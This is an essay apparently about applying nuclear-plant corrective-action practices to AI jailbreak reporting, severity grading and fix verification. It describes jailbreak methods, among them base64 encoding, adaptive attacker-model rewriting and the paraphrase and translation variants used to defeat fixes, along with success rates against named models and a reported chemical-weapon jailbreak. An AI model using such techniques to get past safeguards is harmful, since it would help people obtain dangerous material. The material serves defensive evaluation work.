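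The bounty program at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes problems with the model's behavior and refers people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have read the message and fixed the flaw, but Barton-Cooper had no way to find out. The NRC's suggested questions for nuclear plant workers include whether they get any feedback on the issues they report.

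Google excludes jailbreaks from the reward program for its AI products, though it encourages researchers to report them by other means. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that such a program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google's reason is that fixing these issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

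Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes, that is only a reason not to offer a bounty. A nuclear plant records a corroding pipe even if it can't replace the pipe for years. Google could decline to pay for jailbreaks and still log every one. When it decides not to act, it could record the reason and who gave it, as drug makers do with complaints. Instead, Google offers feedback buttons in its product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found no place to describe how a jailbreak works, no acknowledgement and no way to follow what happened to a report.

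Outside researchers also have less protection than plant employees. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Companies that welcome security research often promise not to take legal action against people who do it in good faith, but it may be unclear whether that promise covers jailbreaks if the policy excludes them. Developers also worry that a record of a reported danger could later help someone sue them.

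### One internal log for every source

Suppose a red-teamer, a contractor and a bounty hunter all find the base64 jailbreak within a month, and a user also complains about a strange answer to an encoded question. If each report goes to a different team, the company may treat them as four small, unrelated problems. If they all go into a shared log, a screener can see that people are finding the same weakness independently, so attackers probably can too. The bounty team could still refuse to pay for a logged report, because logging would no longer depend on whether a report earns a reward.

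A low threshold for logging would help most with odd results that nobody can explain. A tester who sees one alarming answer in 500 tries may assume it was a fluke and not record it. If she logs it, another tester who gets a similar result can compare the two. Managers could also see which teams report very little. A red team that reports little might be testing a safer model, but if outsiders keep finding jailbreaks it missed, the company should be as concerned as an NRC inspector who keeps finding unreported faults.

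An AI log would need tighter access controls than a nuclear plant's. An entry about a worn bearing is harmless to read, but one about a jailbreak may contain a working attack and the dangerous answer it produced. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. A developer could let every employee and contractor add to the log while showing most of them only a summary.

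The larger practical problem is volume. If an automated test sends the model 10,000 harmful requests in base64 and the model complies with 35 percent of them, the same rate as the red-teamer's 7 out of 20, that one test produces 3,500 failures. Screening them at the nuclear plant's $112 each would cost $392,000. There can also be many attack methods. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

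The developer can avoid most of this by logging one finding for each combination of attack method and type of failure. The 3,500 transcripts then become a single entry with a failure rate and a link to the full results. But grouping can hide other weaknesses. If 40 of the attacks succeeded for a reason unrelated to base64, a fix for base64 would leave that weakness in place, so someone should still read a sample of transcripts from each group.

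Nuclear utilities have tried using AI to process their reports. The plant that paid $112 per report cut the cost to about $13 with IBM's Watson software. After further training, the software assigned the right priority 96.9 percent of the time, which would mean about 280 wrong priorities a year across 9,000 reports. Another utility, with about 20,000 reports a year, let its software fully process only about 20 percent of them and left the rest to people. EPRI reports no errors in the severity ratings of that 20 percent.

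High accuracy can also mean little when serious problems are rare. At the utility where fewer than 1 percent of reports were significant, software that called every report minor would be right more than 99 percent of the time and would miss every significant problem. Simple keyword rules have the opposite fault of flagging minor reports as serious. EPRI gives the example of a rule that looks for the name of a safety system and flags a report about an operator who was late for a training session on it. Similarly, an AI developer that searched its log for "weapon" would flag reports about weapons in video games.

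A full nuclear-style program may be too much for a small developer. NCNR said that it and other research reactors lacked the resources for one, and the nuclear industry has tried to cut the paperwork, for instance in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*. A small company could start with a short form like FLARE-AI's and one person who reads every entry. It could also set different thresholds for employee reports and automated results. The company should log every report an employee writes, because the employee has already decided that something looks wrong. It could log an automated result only if it exceeds a failure rate set before the test, or if it shows a kind of failure that isn't in the log yet.

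## How is the seriousness of a finding decided?

A nuclear plant with 10,000 reports a year can't spend a month investigating each one, so a screening group decides how much work each report gets. Drug and device makers often use a numerical risk score to decide this. AI developers have no agreed scale. In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak ended with a leading model going offline.

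### Screening at a nuclear plant

Xcel Energy, which runs the Prairie Island and Monticello plants in Minnesota, had a detailed procedure for grading reports. One of its engineers sent the NRC a copy with the email *Follow-up Discussion Regarding Trends in ISFSI Dose Rates* (Chesnutt, 2014). Each plant's screening team met at least three times a week. It included people from operations, maintenance, engineering and two other departments, which made it harder for any one department to play down its own problems.

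The team put each report in one of four classes. Class A included every significant condition adverse to quality. Federal law requires plants to find the cause of these conditions and prevent them from recurring. Xcel defined them as conditions that could reasonably stop a plant from keeping its reactor coolant system intact, shutting the reactor down safely, or limiting the consequences of an accident. Classes B and C covered other adverse conditions, and class D covered minor matters.

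| Class | Examples | Evaluation | Person responsible | Time for ordinary corrective actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unplanned shutdown; damaged reactor fuel; death on site | Root cause evaluation by default | Manager or above | 60 days |
| B | Failed safety equipment; late safety test | Shorter cause evaluation, or a brief look at the condition if the cause and fix are known | Supervisor or above | 60 days |
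| C | Drawing error that affects operations | Brief look at the condition, or just the fix | Supervisor or above | 90 days |
| D | Drawing error with no effect on operations; lateness for training | None; staff correct the problem or count it in trends | No set rank | Extensions need no approval |

To choose a class, the team asked how bad the consequences were or could have been, and how likely the problem was to recur if nobody acted. If the consequences were serious and the chance of recurrence was medium or high, the problem was class A. If the consequences were medium, it was class A when the chance of recurrence was high and class B otherwise. The team then asked how much anyone knew about the cause and the fix, since a less understood problem needed a deeper evaluation.

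Suppose this team had graded the emergency pump with the worn bearing. The plant has other pumps, so the team might call the consequences medium. Nobody has opened the pump yet, so the cause and the fix are unknown. If the team thinks another failure is likely, the report goes into class A and gets a root cause evaluation, a full search for the underlying cause. If it thinks another failure is only moderately likely, the report goes into class B and gets a shorter evaluation, in which the investigator might stop at the worn bearing and never read the maintenance instruction that names the wrong grease. The team therefore has to guess the chance of recurrence before it knows the cause, and if it guesses too low, it may never find the cause.

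The class also determined who could extend a deadline. Investigators had 30 days for a root cause evaluation, and only a management review board could give them longer. For ordinary corrective actions in classes A and B, a manager had to approve the first extension and a senior manager had to approve any later ones. Even in class C, staff had to record why they needed more time and what risk the delay created.

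The plant left Class D reports out of its statistics on the size and age of its backlog. This makes sense for a report that someone was late for training, but it also means that a department could improve its figures by getting its problems graded as D. NRC inspectors check for wrong grades. Under NRC guidance, one misgraded significant condition is enough for a critical observation, while for lesser conditions inspectors look for repeated errors.

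Grades could change as staff learned more. If an engineer found that a problem was more or less serious than it had seemed, he could ask the team to screen it again, but he couldn't change the grade himself.

### Extent of condition

Besides the extent of condition, plant staff may review the extent of cause, which for the pump means looking for other instructions that name the wrong grease. The reviewer has to decide how widely to look, because if she checks only pumps, she will miss the two fans and the valve motor that ran hot after mechanics used the same grease on them. Some problems also affect more than one plant, so the NRC suggests that inspectors look at a company's central records as well as each site's. It mentions trouble with biodiesel fuel as an example of what inspectors can find in the central records.

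At Xcel, the depth of this work depended on the problem's class. For a class B problem with a known cause and fix, an extent-of-condition review, which checks whether the same problem exists elsewhere, was optional. The grading table for class C didn't include one. Skipping the review saves time, but a small fault in 40 places may be more serious than a large fault in one, and the team can't know how many places are affected without looking. It seems safer to treat the first grade as provisional and do at least a quick search before settling on a low grade.

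### The NRC's colors

A plant classifies a problem to decide how to handle it. The NRC separately assigns a color to a company's failure to do something properly, and uses it to decide how closely to supervise the plant. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. For failures that raise the chance of damage to the reactor core, white starts at an increase of one in a million per year, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000.

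In 2025, the NRC issued a white finding about an emergency diesel generator at Waterford 3 in Louisiana. The plant's operator had not developed and carried out adequate maintenance instructions for a connection in the generator's fuel control linkage, according to Entergy's *Reply to a Notice of Violation, EAF-RIV-2025-0090* (2025). The company presented its information to the NRC at a conference in May, and the agency settled on white in June. The rating applied to the poor instructions, much as it would apply to an instruction that named the wrong grease rather than to the worn bearing.

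Each white issue leads to an extra inspection. Under the NRC procedure, inspectors check that the company understands the root causes, has identified the extent of condition and extent of cause, and has taken sufficient corrective action. If a plant has several ratings above green, the NRC also assesses both extents independently, under its *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021).

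Xcel linked the two systems by putting NRC findings above green in class A and green findings in class B. Even findings with the NRC's lowest color therefore got the plant's second-highest class.

### NEI 16-07 and the case for fewer investigations

Many in the nuclear industry came to think plants were doing too much formal investigation. NEI proposed reserving corrective action programs for the most significant issues and letting managers handle the rest through other approved processes. Its later bulletin, *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Reliability*, promoted common practices and tools for reducing the administrative burden.

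The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant owners, reported that Prairie Island had cut its backlog of corrective actions by 90 percent. The figure doesn't show whether the plant became any safer, because a plant can shrink its backlog by finishing more actions or by starting fewer, and the alliance praised its members for starting fewer.

In May 2017, NEI sent the NRC a draft guideline on grading, NEI 16-07. According to *Improvement of Corrective Action Program (CAP) in Decommissioning Plant* (Uesaka and Murakami, 2024), the guideline grades a condition by whether someone's performance was deficient and how much the condition affects the areas that the NRC monitors. The draft called for a root cause analysis only if a significant condition had high risk and its cause was ambiguous or complex. A lighter investigation would be enough in all other cases.

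This would save work on simple problems. If a mechanic can see that nobody tightened a bolt, a month of interviews may add very little. NCNR, the federal research reactor center, likewise told its staff in 2023, "Not everything needs a Root Cause." Xcel's 2014 table also allowed a lighter evaluation for a class A problem if people already knew enough about its cause and fix.

The NRC explained several concerns in *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft* (2017). If a lighter analysis found the wrong cause for a significant condition, the plant could break the law. Moving other adverse conditions out of the main program could make trends and growing backlogs harder to see. The draft also let a plant only limit the harm from a repeat if eliminating the condition wasn't practical, but the law requires action to prevent the repeat.

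The NRC neither endorsed nor rejected the draft. Its September 2026 inspection procedure lists NEI 16-07 among the unendorsed industry documents that plants may commit to follow. NEI was right that investigations should differ in depth, but the test of whether a cause is "clear" worries me more for something like the pump than for an untightened bolt. A worn bearing looks like a clear cause until someone asks why it wore out.

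### Risk scores at drug and device makers

Drug and device makers usually define risk as a combination of the severity and probability of harm. Many also consider detectability, or how likely the company is to notice the fault before it hurts anyone. In a common method, staff rate each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. A high detectability rating means the fault is hard to detect. The company might open a CAPA for any problem that scores above 100.

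The weakness of this method is that it can rank a nuisance above a potentially fatal fault. Suppose the insulin pump company's cracked battery covers are a nuisance (severity 3), fairly common (6) and moderately hard to spot in the factory (5). Their score is 90. A software fault could deliver a fatal overdose (severity 10), but the company thinks it very unlikely (2) and fairly easy to detect (4). Its score is 80, so the company would deal with the cracked covers first.

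The ratings are only rankings, so multiplying them as if they were measurements is misleading. A severity of 10 doesn't mean twice as bad as a severity of 5, and good inspection at the factory doesn't make a death acceptable. A small change in one rating can also decide whether a CAPA is required. If staff raise the detectability rating for the covers from 5 to 6, the score rises to 108 and the company must open a CAPA, so staff who want to avoid the work have a reason to leave the rating at 5.

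A company can reduce these problems by using a table like Xcel's, in which the worst consequences put a finding in a high class almost regardless of the other answers. In 2019, American and German car industry groups similarly replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is highly capable at cyberattacks. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful to attackers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes what followed. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department used export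 controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including those in the United States. Anthropic then cut off public access entirely. The US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the evidence was only verbal. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

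Both statements could be true. A narrow jailbreak can still be very dangerous, and a credible partner can report one that gives attackers nothing new. Neither statement addresses what an attacker could do with this jailbreak that he couldn't do already. With an agreed scale, both sides would have had to answer that question and would have needed better evidence, since a score based on a verbal account is still mostly a guess.

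CNAS proposed that the government grade each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The grade would also depend on whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long conversations and extended autonomous work.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

By 4 July Anthropic had restored the model worldwide and published a draft scale of its own, as reported by Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Quartz reported that Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. The score has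 four parts:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools and information that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a band. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

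The base64 jailbreak from the earlier example would score high on discoverability because the trick is well known, and high on ease of weaponization because anyone can encode a sentence. But the finding would be CJS-0 if the model only repeated what textbooks say about water control systems, and could be critical if its answers would save an expert attacker weeks of work. The attack's failure in 13 of 20 tries would make the finding only slightly less serious, since an attacker can see a refusal and try again.

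Adding scores has some of the same problems as multiplying them. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability gets zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability would let an attacker into half the world's servers. To deal with this, Anthropic lets an assessor raise the computed band but not lower it. The assessor can raise it if, for example, a single output is dangerous enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings.

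These rules matter because another published score can rank a harmless jailbreak above a dangerous one. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty program 0DIN, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of developers and models affected accounts for 40 percent of the score, flexibility across subjects for 30 percent and the danger of the outputs for 30 percent. A fully flexible jailbreak that works on every model but produces nothing dangerous would score 7.0. If testers tried one model from each of six developers and found an equally flexible jailbreak that worked on only one of them but produced the most dangerous possible outputs, it would score about 6.7. On Anthropic's scale, the harmless jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

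#### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a lot and rated well above zero. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

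That is a sensible way to judge urgency, because blocking a model from finding a flaw that any scanner can find protects almost nobody. But it could lead a developer to underrate the jailbreak itself. A careful researcher might demonstrate a new technique on an old flaw because that is safer. The demonstration would show no capability gain, but the same technique might also get the model to find flaws that nobody has found yet. The assessor should test what else the technique makes possible before accepting a score of zero for capability gain.

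If several developers' models share a weakness, each developer could cite the others' models as evidence that attackers already have the capability. Every developer's finding would then get a lower grade without anyone fixing anything. A nuclear plant can't downgrade a finding about a faulty pump just because another plant has one too. Comparing an AI model with tools attackers already have does help show how much risk the model adds, but the developer should record which tools it used as the baseline and whether they have the same unfixed jailbreak.

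In late November 2026, almost five months after publishing the scale, Anthropic still described it as an early draft.

### Grading AI test findings

Anthropic designed its scale to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. To use the scale the way a plant uses its classes, a developer would have to assign duties to each band before any findings arrive. A critical finding might require a senior executive as owner, restricted access within a day, and tests of the same attack on all the company's models. A low one might require only a log entry and a retest on the next model. CNAS similarly wants the government to match its responses to severity, from a patch to cutting off public access. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a list before June, they could still have argued about which band applied, but they would have known what each band required.

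The nuclear rule for how deeply to investigate a finding would need to change for AI. At Xcel, an unknown cause called for a deeper evaluation. Developers often can't determine why a model behaves as it does, so under that rule nearly every serious finding would require a full root cause evaluation, and many of these would end with a guess. An extent-of-condition review is more practical, because testers can try an attack on other models, languages and subjects without knowing why it works. I would make the breadth of that review depend on the finding's grade and leave the search for a cause more open-ended.

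Plants have some practice with problems that nobody can explain. Xcel's screeners added a special label to abnormal conditions whose significance they couldn't readily understand. NRC inspectors check whether staff follow the program's rules when an evaluation of a serious event finds no cause. An AI developer could also label a finding as unexplained, so that people don't treat a low initial grade as final.

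Anthropic's floor should transfer well, since a company with a launch date has a reason to argue for a lower grade. But it gives less protection than it seems to, because someone who can't lower the final band can still give the jailbreak a lower score for capability gain or breadth. The developer should keep the evidence for each score so that reviewers can check it.

Regrading is more important for AI findings than for pump faults, because a jailbreak becomes easier to obtain when someone posts it online and may become more dangerous when the developer releases a more capable model. The developer could require a new grade after either event, and whenever an extent-of-condition review finds the weakness elsewhere. Its records should also distinguish a lowered grade from a fix, because a jailbreak that falls from CJS-3 to CJS-0 as public tools improve still works.

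The CJS scale can't grade every test finding. GPT-4o's excessive flattery, for example, involved no attacker, so it would make little sense to ask how much capability the fault gave one. A developer would need different questions to grade deception, bad medical advice or an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it could use the same classes and deadlines for all of them, as Xcel did for broken equipment, injuries and drawing errors.

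## How is a fix shown to have worked?

When a plant manager says a pump is fixed, she could mean that mechanics fitted a new bearing, that the pump then passed its test, or that it has kept passing for a year. Each claim needs its own check, because the new bearing could be faulty, and even a sound one will wear out like the old one if the maintenance instruction still names the wrong grease.

NRC inspectors check separately that the plant tracks every action meant to prevent a repeat until it is complete, and that the completed work dealt with the original problem. They also check that staff later reviewed whether those actions were effective and developed new ones if they weren't. It counts against a plant if its staff repeatedly fail to notice that finished work didn't correct the fault.

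For the base64 jailbreak, the corrective action might be a filter that decodes text before the model reads it. Someone has to confirm that the filter runs on the company's website, its API and its partners' products. Testers then check whether the model still answers the encoded request. It takes months of real attacks and at least one new model for the developer to learn whether the fix has lasted.

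### Effectiveness reviews at nuclear plants

When staff choose a corrective action, they should also plan its effectiveness review by writing down what they will measure, what result would count as success, and how long they will wait before measuring. If they leave this until later, they may pick whichever measure makes the fix look best. The NRC's criteria for these reviews don't set a waiting period or pass mark, so each plant has to choose its own.

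For the pump with the wrong grease, the plan could use the vibration limit from the pump's routine tests. Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, the alert range for a centrifugal pump's vibration generally starts at 2.5 times the reference value. The plant might require four consecutive quarterly tests below that limit, which would take a year. It should also check which grease the mechanics used at each service, because a pump may run smoothly for a year on the wrong grease.

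Four clean tests may be weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose that before the repair the pump failed one quarterly test in four, at random. If the repair achieved nothing, the pump would still pass four tests in a row about 32 percent of the time. The plant would need 11 clean tests, or nearly three years, to bring that chance below 5 percent. Engineers can learn faster from the vibration readings. If the vibration rises from 1.2 to 1.9 times the reference value over the year, the pump passes every test, but the bearing is probably wearing out again.

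A plant can also pass its own review by loosening the acceptance criteria. NRC inspectors treat revised criteria as a possible sign that staff have come to accept a degraded condition. For some of the problems they sample, inspectors look back at least five years, because faults such as pipe erosion develop too slowly to show up in a one-year review.

Sometimes the permanent repair has to wait, for instance until the reactor next shuts down for refueling. If a plant defers or cancels a corrective action, the NRC expects it to evaluate the decision and consider temporary measures. An AI developer is in a similar position when it blocks a jailbreak with a quick filter and plans to retrain the model later. The filter may be a good temporary measure, but the finding should stay open until the developer retrains the model or records a decision that the filter is enough.

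### Verification at device makers

After the insulin pump company raises the temperature of its molding machine, its engineers have to check for new problems as well as for cracks. For example, hotter plastic may shrink more as it cools, so a cover that no longer cracks might let in water.

Device makers often express the pass mark as a level of confidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the new covers survive a drop, the company can drop 299 of them, and none can crack. If it only needs to show that at least 95 percent survive, 59 covers are enough. Companies usually set the stricter standard for faults that could hurt someone.

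FDA inspectors have used similar statistics. The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999) gave them sampling tables that linked the number of records they read to their confidence about how common a problem was. It also included an instruction to verify that companies re-audited deficient areas.

The drop test shows only that new covers are strong. To learn whether the cracks have stopped, the company has to wait for customers to use the pumps. If the old covers usually cracked after four months, a review at 90 days would find very few complaints even if the fault were still there. The company might instead count complaints for nine months after the first corrected pumps reach customers, and require fewer than 1 per 1,000 pumps, down from 12. It should use the rate because the number of complaints also falls when sales fall.

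Checking the next few batches may not tell a drug maker much about whether a fix worked. If a faulty mixer spoils one batch in ten, three good batches in a row would happen 73 percent of the time without any repair.

### What 300 clean tries show

AI developers have an advantage here, since they can run more tests of a model in an afternoon than a plant will ever run on a pump. The results are also easy to misread. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it refuses n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 percent:

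(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If testers see no forbidden answers in 300 tries, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The device maker dropped 299 covers because that many drops without a failure would give about the same bound.

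The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 1 percent, fewer than 5 percent of such test runs would come out clean. It holds only if the testers set the number of tries beforehand and count all of them. Suppose a team keeps patching the model and retesting it until a run of 300 tries comes out clean. If none of the patches works and the failure rate stays at 1 percent, the team has about a 40 percent chance of getting a clean run within ten attempts.

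A failure rate below 1 percent can also be far too high. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a model would pass the 300-try test 74 percent of the time, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the jailbreak yields weapons instructions, one success may be enough. To limit the attacker's chance to 5 percent over 1,000 tries, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.005 percent, which would take roughly 58,000 clean tries to show.

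### Attackers who learn from refusals

Even 58,000 clean tries would prove much less than that if they were all alike. Repeating one prompt measures the failure rate only for that prompt at those settings. At temperature zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 300 repeats are barely more informative than one. Real attackers also read each refusal and change their approach, so their next try isn't a random draw from the prompts the developer tested.

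Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Six fixed disguises, including base64, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17 percent). In another set of attacks, a second AI model rewrote its prompts in response to Opus's answers, following up the promising versions and dropping the rest. These attacks succeeded on 667 of the 7,826 requests (8.5 percent). The comparison isn't quite even, because each of these searches used several prompts but counts as one attempt. Still, a developer that retested only with fixed disguises would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do.

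Repairs to ordinary software have the same problem. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which a defender repeatedly changed a program's code and an attacker tried to break in again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted a change. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker then read the patch and found a way past it. Blocking the original attack is therefore a weak test of a repair. The 98 percent win rate isn't the failure rate of patches in general, because the rounds came from continuing sessions and weren't independent. Unlike the attacker in these contests, most people who attack a commercial AI model can't read its patch.

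*P2Patch* (2026) traced gaps that official fixes for published software flaws had left open. Some of those gaps remained in August 2026.

### Variants and excess refusals

A developer could make the original base64 prompt fail by blocking that exact string. This fix would pass every retest that used the same prompt, but an attacker could get around it by adding a comma. A useful retest therefore needs variants of the attack, as well as harmless prompts that resemble it. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything would pass.

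Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 confirmed jailbreak failures, 50 from each of eight open models. For each failure, they generated 19 harmful variants by paraphrasing the prompt, translating it, or changing its spelling, punctuation or capitals. They also generated ten harmless prompts for each, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. They then applied four repair methods to four of the models. All four methods are forms of activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations as it runs but not its trained weights.

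The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The harmful prompts include the original ones. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 points |
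| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |

AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and AST stopped about the same share of harmful prompts, but with AST the model also refused more than half of the harmless ones, which testers would miss if they counted only harmful prompts. With CAST, the model began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts that it used to answer. Its MMLU score hardly changed, so a developer that relied on a general capability test would have missed this. None of the four repairs stopped more than about nine in ten of the harmful prompts.

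The unrepaired model already refused 31 percent of the harmful prompts, even though each set of prompts started from one that had worked. A small change in wording is enough to stop some jailbreaks from working. If testers try three variants after a fix and see three refusals, the fix may not be the cause. They should run the same variants on the old version for comparison.

These were small models, and commercial developers also use retraining and separate filters, so the exact percentages won't apply to commercial models. But the tradeoff extends beyond activation steering. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) found that defenses against jailbreaks often made models much less useful.

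The measured success of an attack also depends on how testers combine results across its variants. Suppose three variants each work on 20 of 100 harmful requests. An attacker who tries all three gets 20 answers if they work on the same requests, and 60 if there is no overlap. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that defenders use this combined figure, which it calls union coverage, when deciding what to patch first.

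All these percentages depend on who or what judges the answers. Canesse and colleagues compared their automatic classifier with human readers on 202 answers. The two agreed 92.6 percent of the time, and the classifier mistook 4 of 124 compliant answers for refusals. Franco's five judge models disagreed far more. Of the same 6,840 suspected successes, one judge confirmed 20 percent and another 66.5 percent. A developer that used the second judge for the original test and the first for the retest could cut its measured failure rate by more than half without changing the model.

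Judges also have to read the whole answer. In a sample of attacks that all five of Franco's judges had confirmed as successful, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal or an educational tone, and most of those then supplied what the attacker wanted. Software that looks for "I can't help with that" in the first line would count these as refusals.

### Later models

A fix can be lost when a developer replaces its model, as it can when a company updates ordinary software. *Okara* (2026) followed Android apps with a flaw that lets an attacker intercept their supposedly secure connections. In 39 percent of cases, developers reintroduced the flaw after fixing it.

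Franco's study includes a similar comparison for AI models. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same 7,826 requests with two kinds of attack, the search that adapts to the model's answers and a single attempt at persuasion.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search, all requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
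| Adaptive search, cybersecurity requests | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive search, child-safety requests | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Single persuasion attempt, all requests | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

The improvement on child safety continued into Fable 5.1, and most of the improvement on cybersecurity remained, but resistance to persuasion got much worse. A developer that had closed a persuasion finding after testing Fable 5 would have needed to reopen it one release later.

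The study used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which probably explains some of the increase but wouldn't explain the lower child-safety figure. Fable 5 also answered only 56 percent of the prompts, compared with 76 percent for Fable 5.1, and returned an empty response to many of the rest. Among the prompts they answered, the two models were fairly close under adaptive search (9.7 and 12.1 percent) but still far apart under persuasion (0.7 and 9.5 percent). Some of Fable 5's apparent robustness came from not answering, so both figures are worth reporting after a fix.

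Other studies disagree about whether newer models resist jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally worked less well on newer ones. *PandaGuard* (2025) found no consistent improvement over time, and some newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, did worse than their predecessors. Even if models are improving on average, a developer can't close a particular finding on that basis. *JailMeter* also found that some smaller models resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow the instructions. A developer might record such a jailbreak as fixed and then see it work again on a more capable successor.

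A routine change in training can also alter which attacks succeed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how closely pairs of models matched in their vulnerability to the same prompts. The correlation averaged 0.81 for models trained by the same recipe, so even they had somewhat different weaknesses. When only the safety examples in the training data differed, the correlation on 2,000 prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak was 0.39, compared with 0.85 for models trained on the same examples. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, it stayed around 0.8. The comparison covers only one alternative set of safety examples, but it is a good reason to retest old findings after any change to safety training, even one unrelated to those findings.

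### A stronger retest for the base64 finding

The developer in the base64 example could write the following plan when it chooses the fix. The numbers are illustrative, and a more dangerous finding would need stricter ones.

| Check | What the testers do | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| The fix is in place | Look for the new filter on the website, the programming interface and partners' products | Running on all of them |
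| Original attack | Send the recorded prompt 300 times at normal settings | No forbidden answers |
| Unseen variants | Make 3,000 tries with encodings, languages and requests that the engineers haven't seen | No forbidden answers |
| Fresh attackers | Give five people who didn't work on the fix two days each to get past it | No useful forbidden answers |
| Excess refusals | Send 1,000 harmless requests, some in base64 and some about water systems | Refusals rise by no more than 1 percentage point |
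| Staying fixed | Watch real traffic for 90 days, and rerun every test on each later model | The same limits |

The 3,000 clean tries would put the failure rate below about 0.1 percent, but only for that mix of variants. The fresh attackers look for variants that the mix left out. The developer should tell them how the fix works, because they have only two days and real attackers will have longer to figure it out.

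*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests that the developer edit each jailbreak that testers find into several variations and give each variation to a different member of the red team. This shows how the patching process handles many similar attacks and avoids relying on a single trial, which one lucky or unlucky tester could distort.

The prompt variants used to test a fix have to stay hidden from the engineers who make it. Once engineers have trained the model on a prompt, its refusal of that prompt is very weak evidence that it will refuse others. If a hidden variant succeeds, the finding stays open and the engineers can have that variant, but the testers need new ones for the next round. They should also keep adding new kinds of attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that different jailbreaks came to dominate the attacks in its data over time, so a set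 of tests written this year may miss what most attackers use next year.

A rerun takes much less work than the original investigation because the prompts and limits already exist. Plants don't save as much work, because someone has to run the pump.

### A Gemini training run that hid its shortcuts

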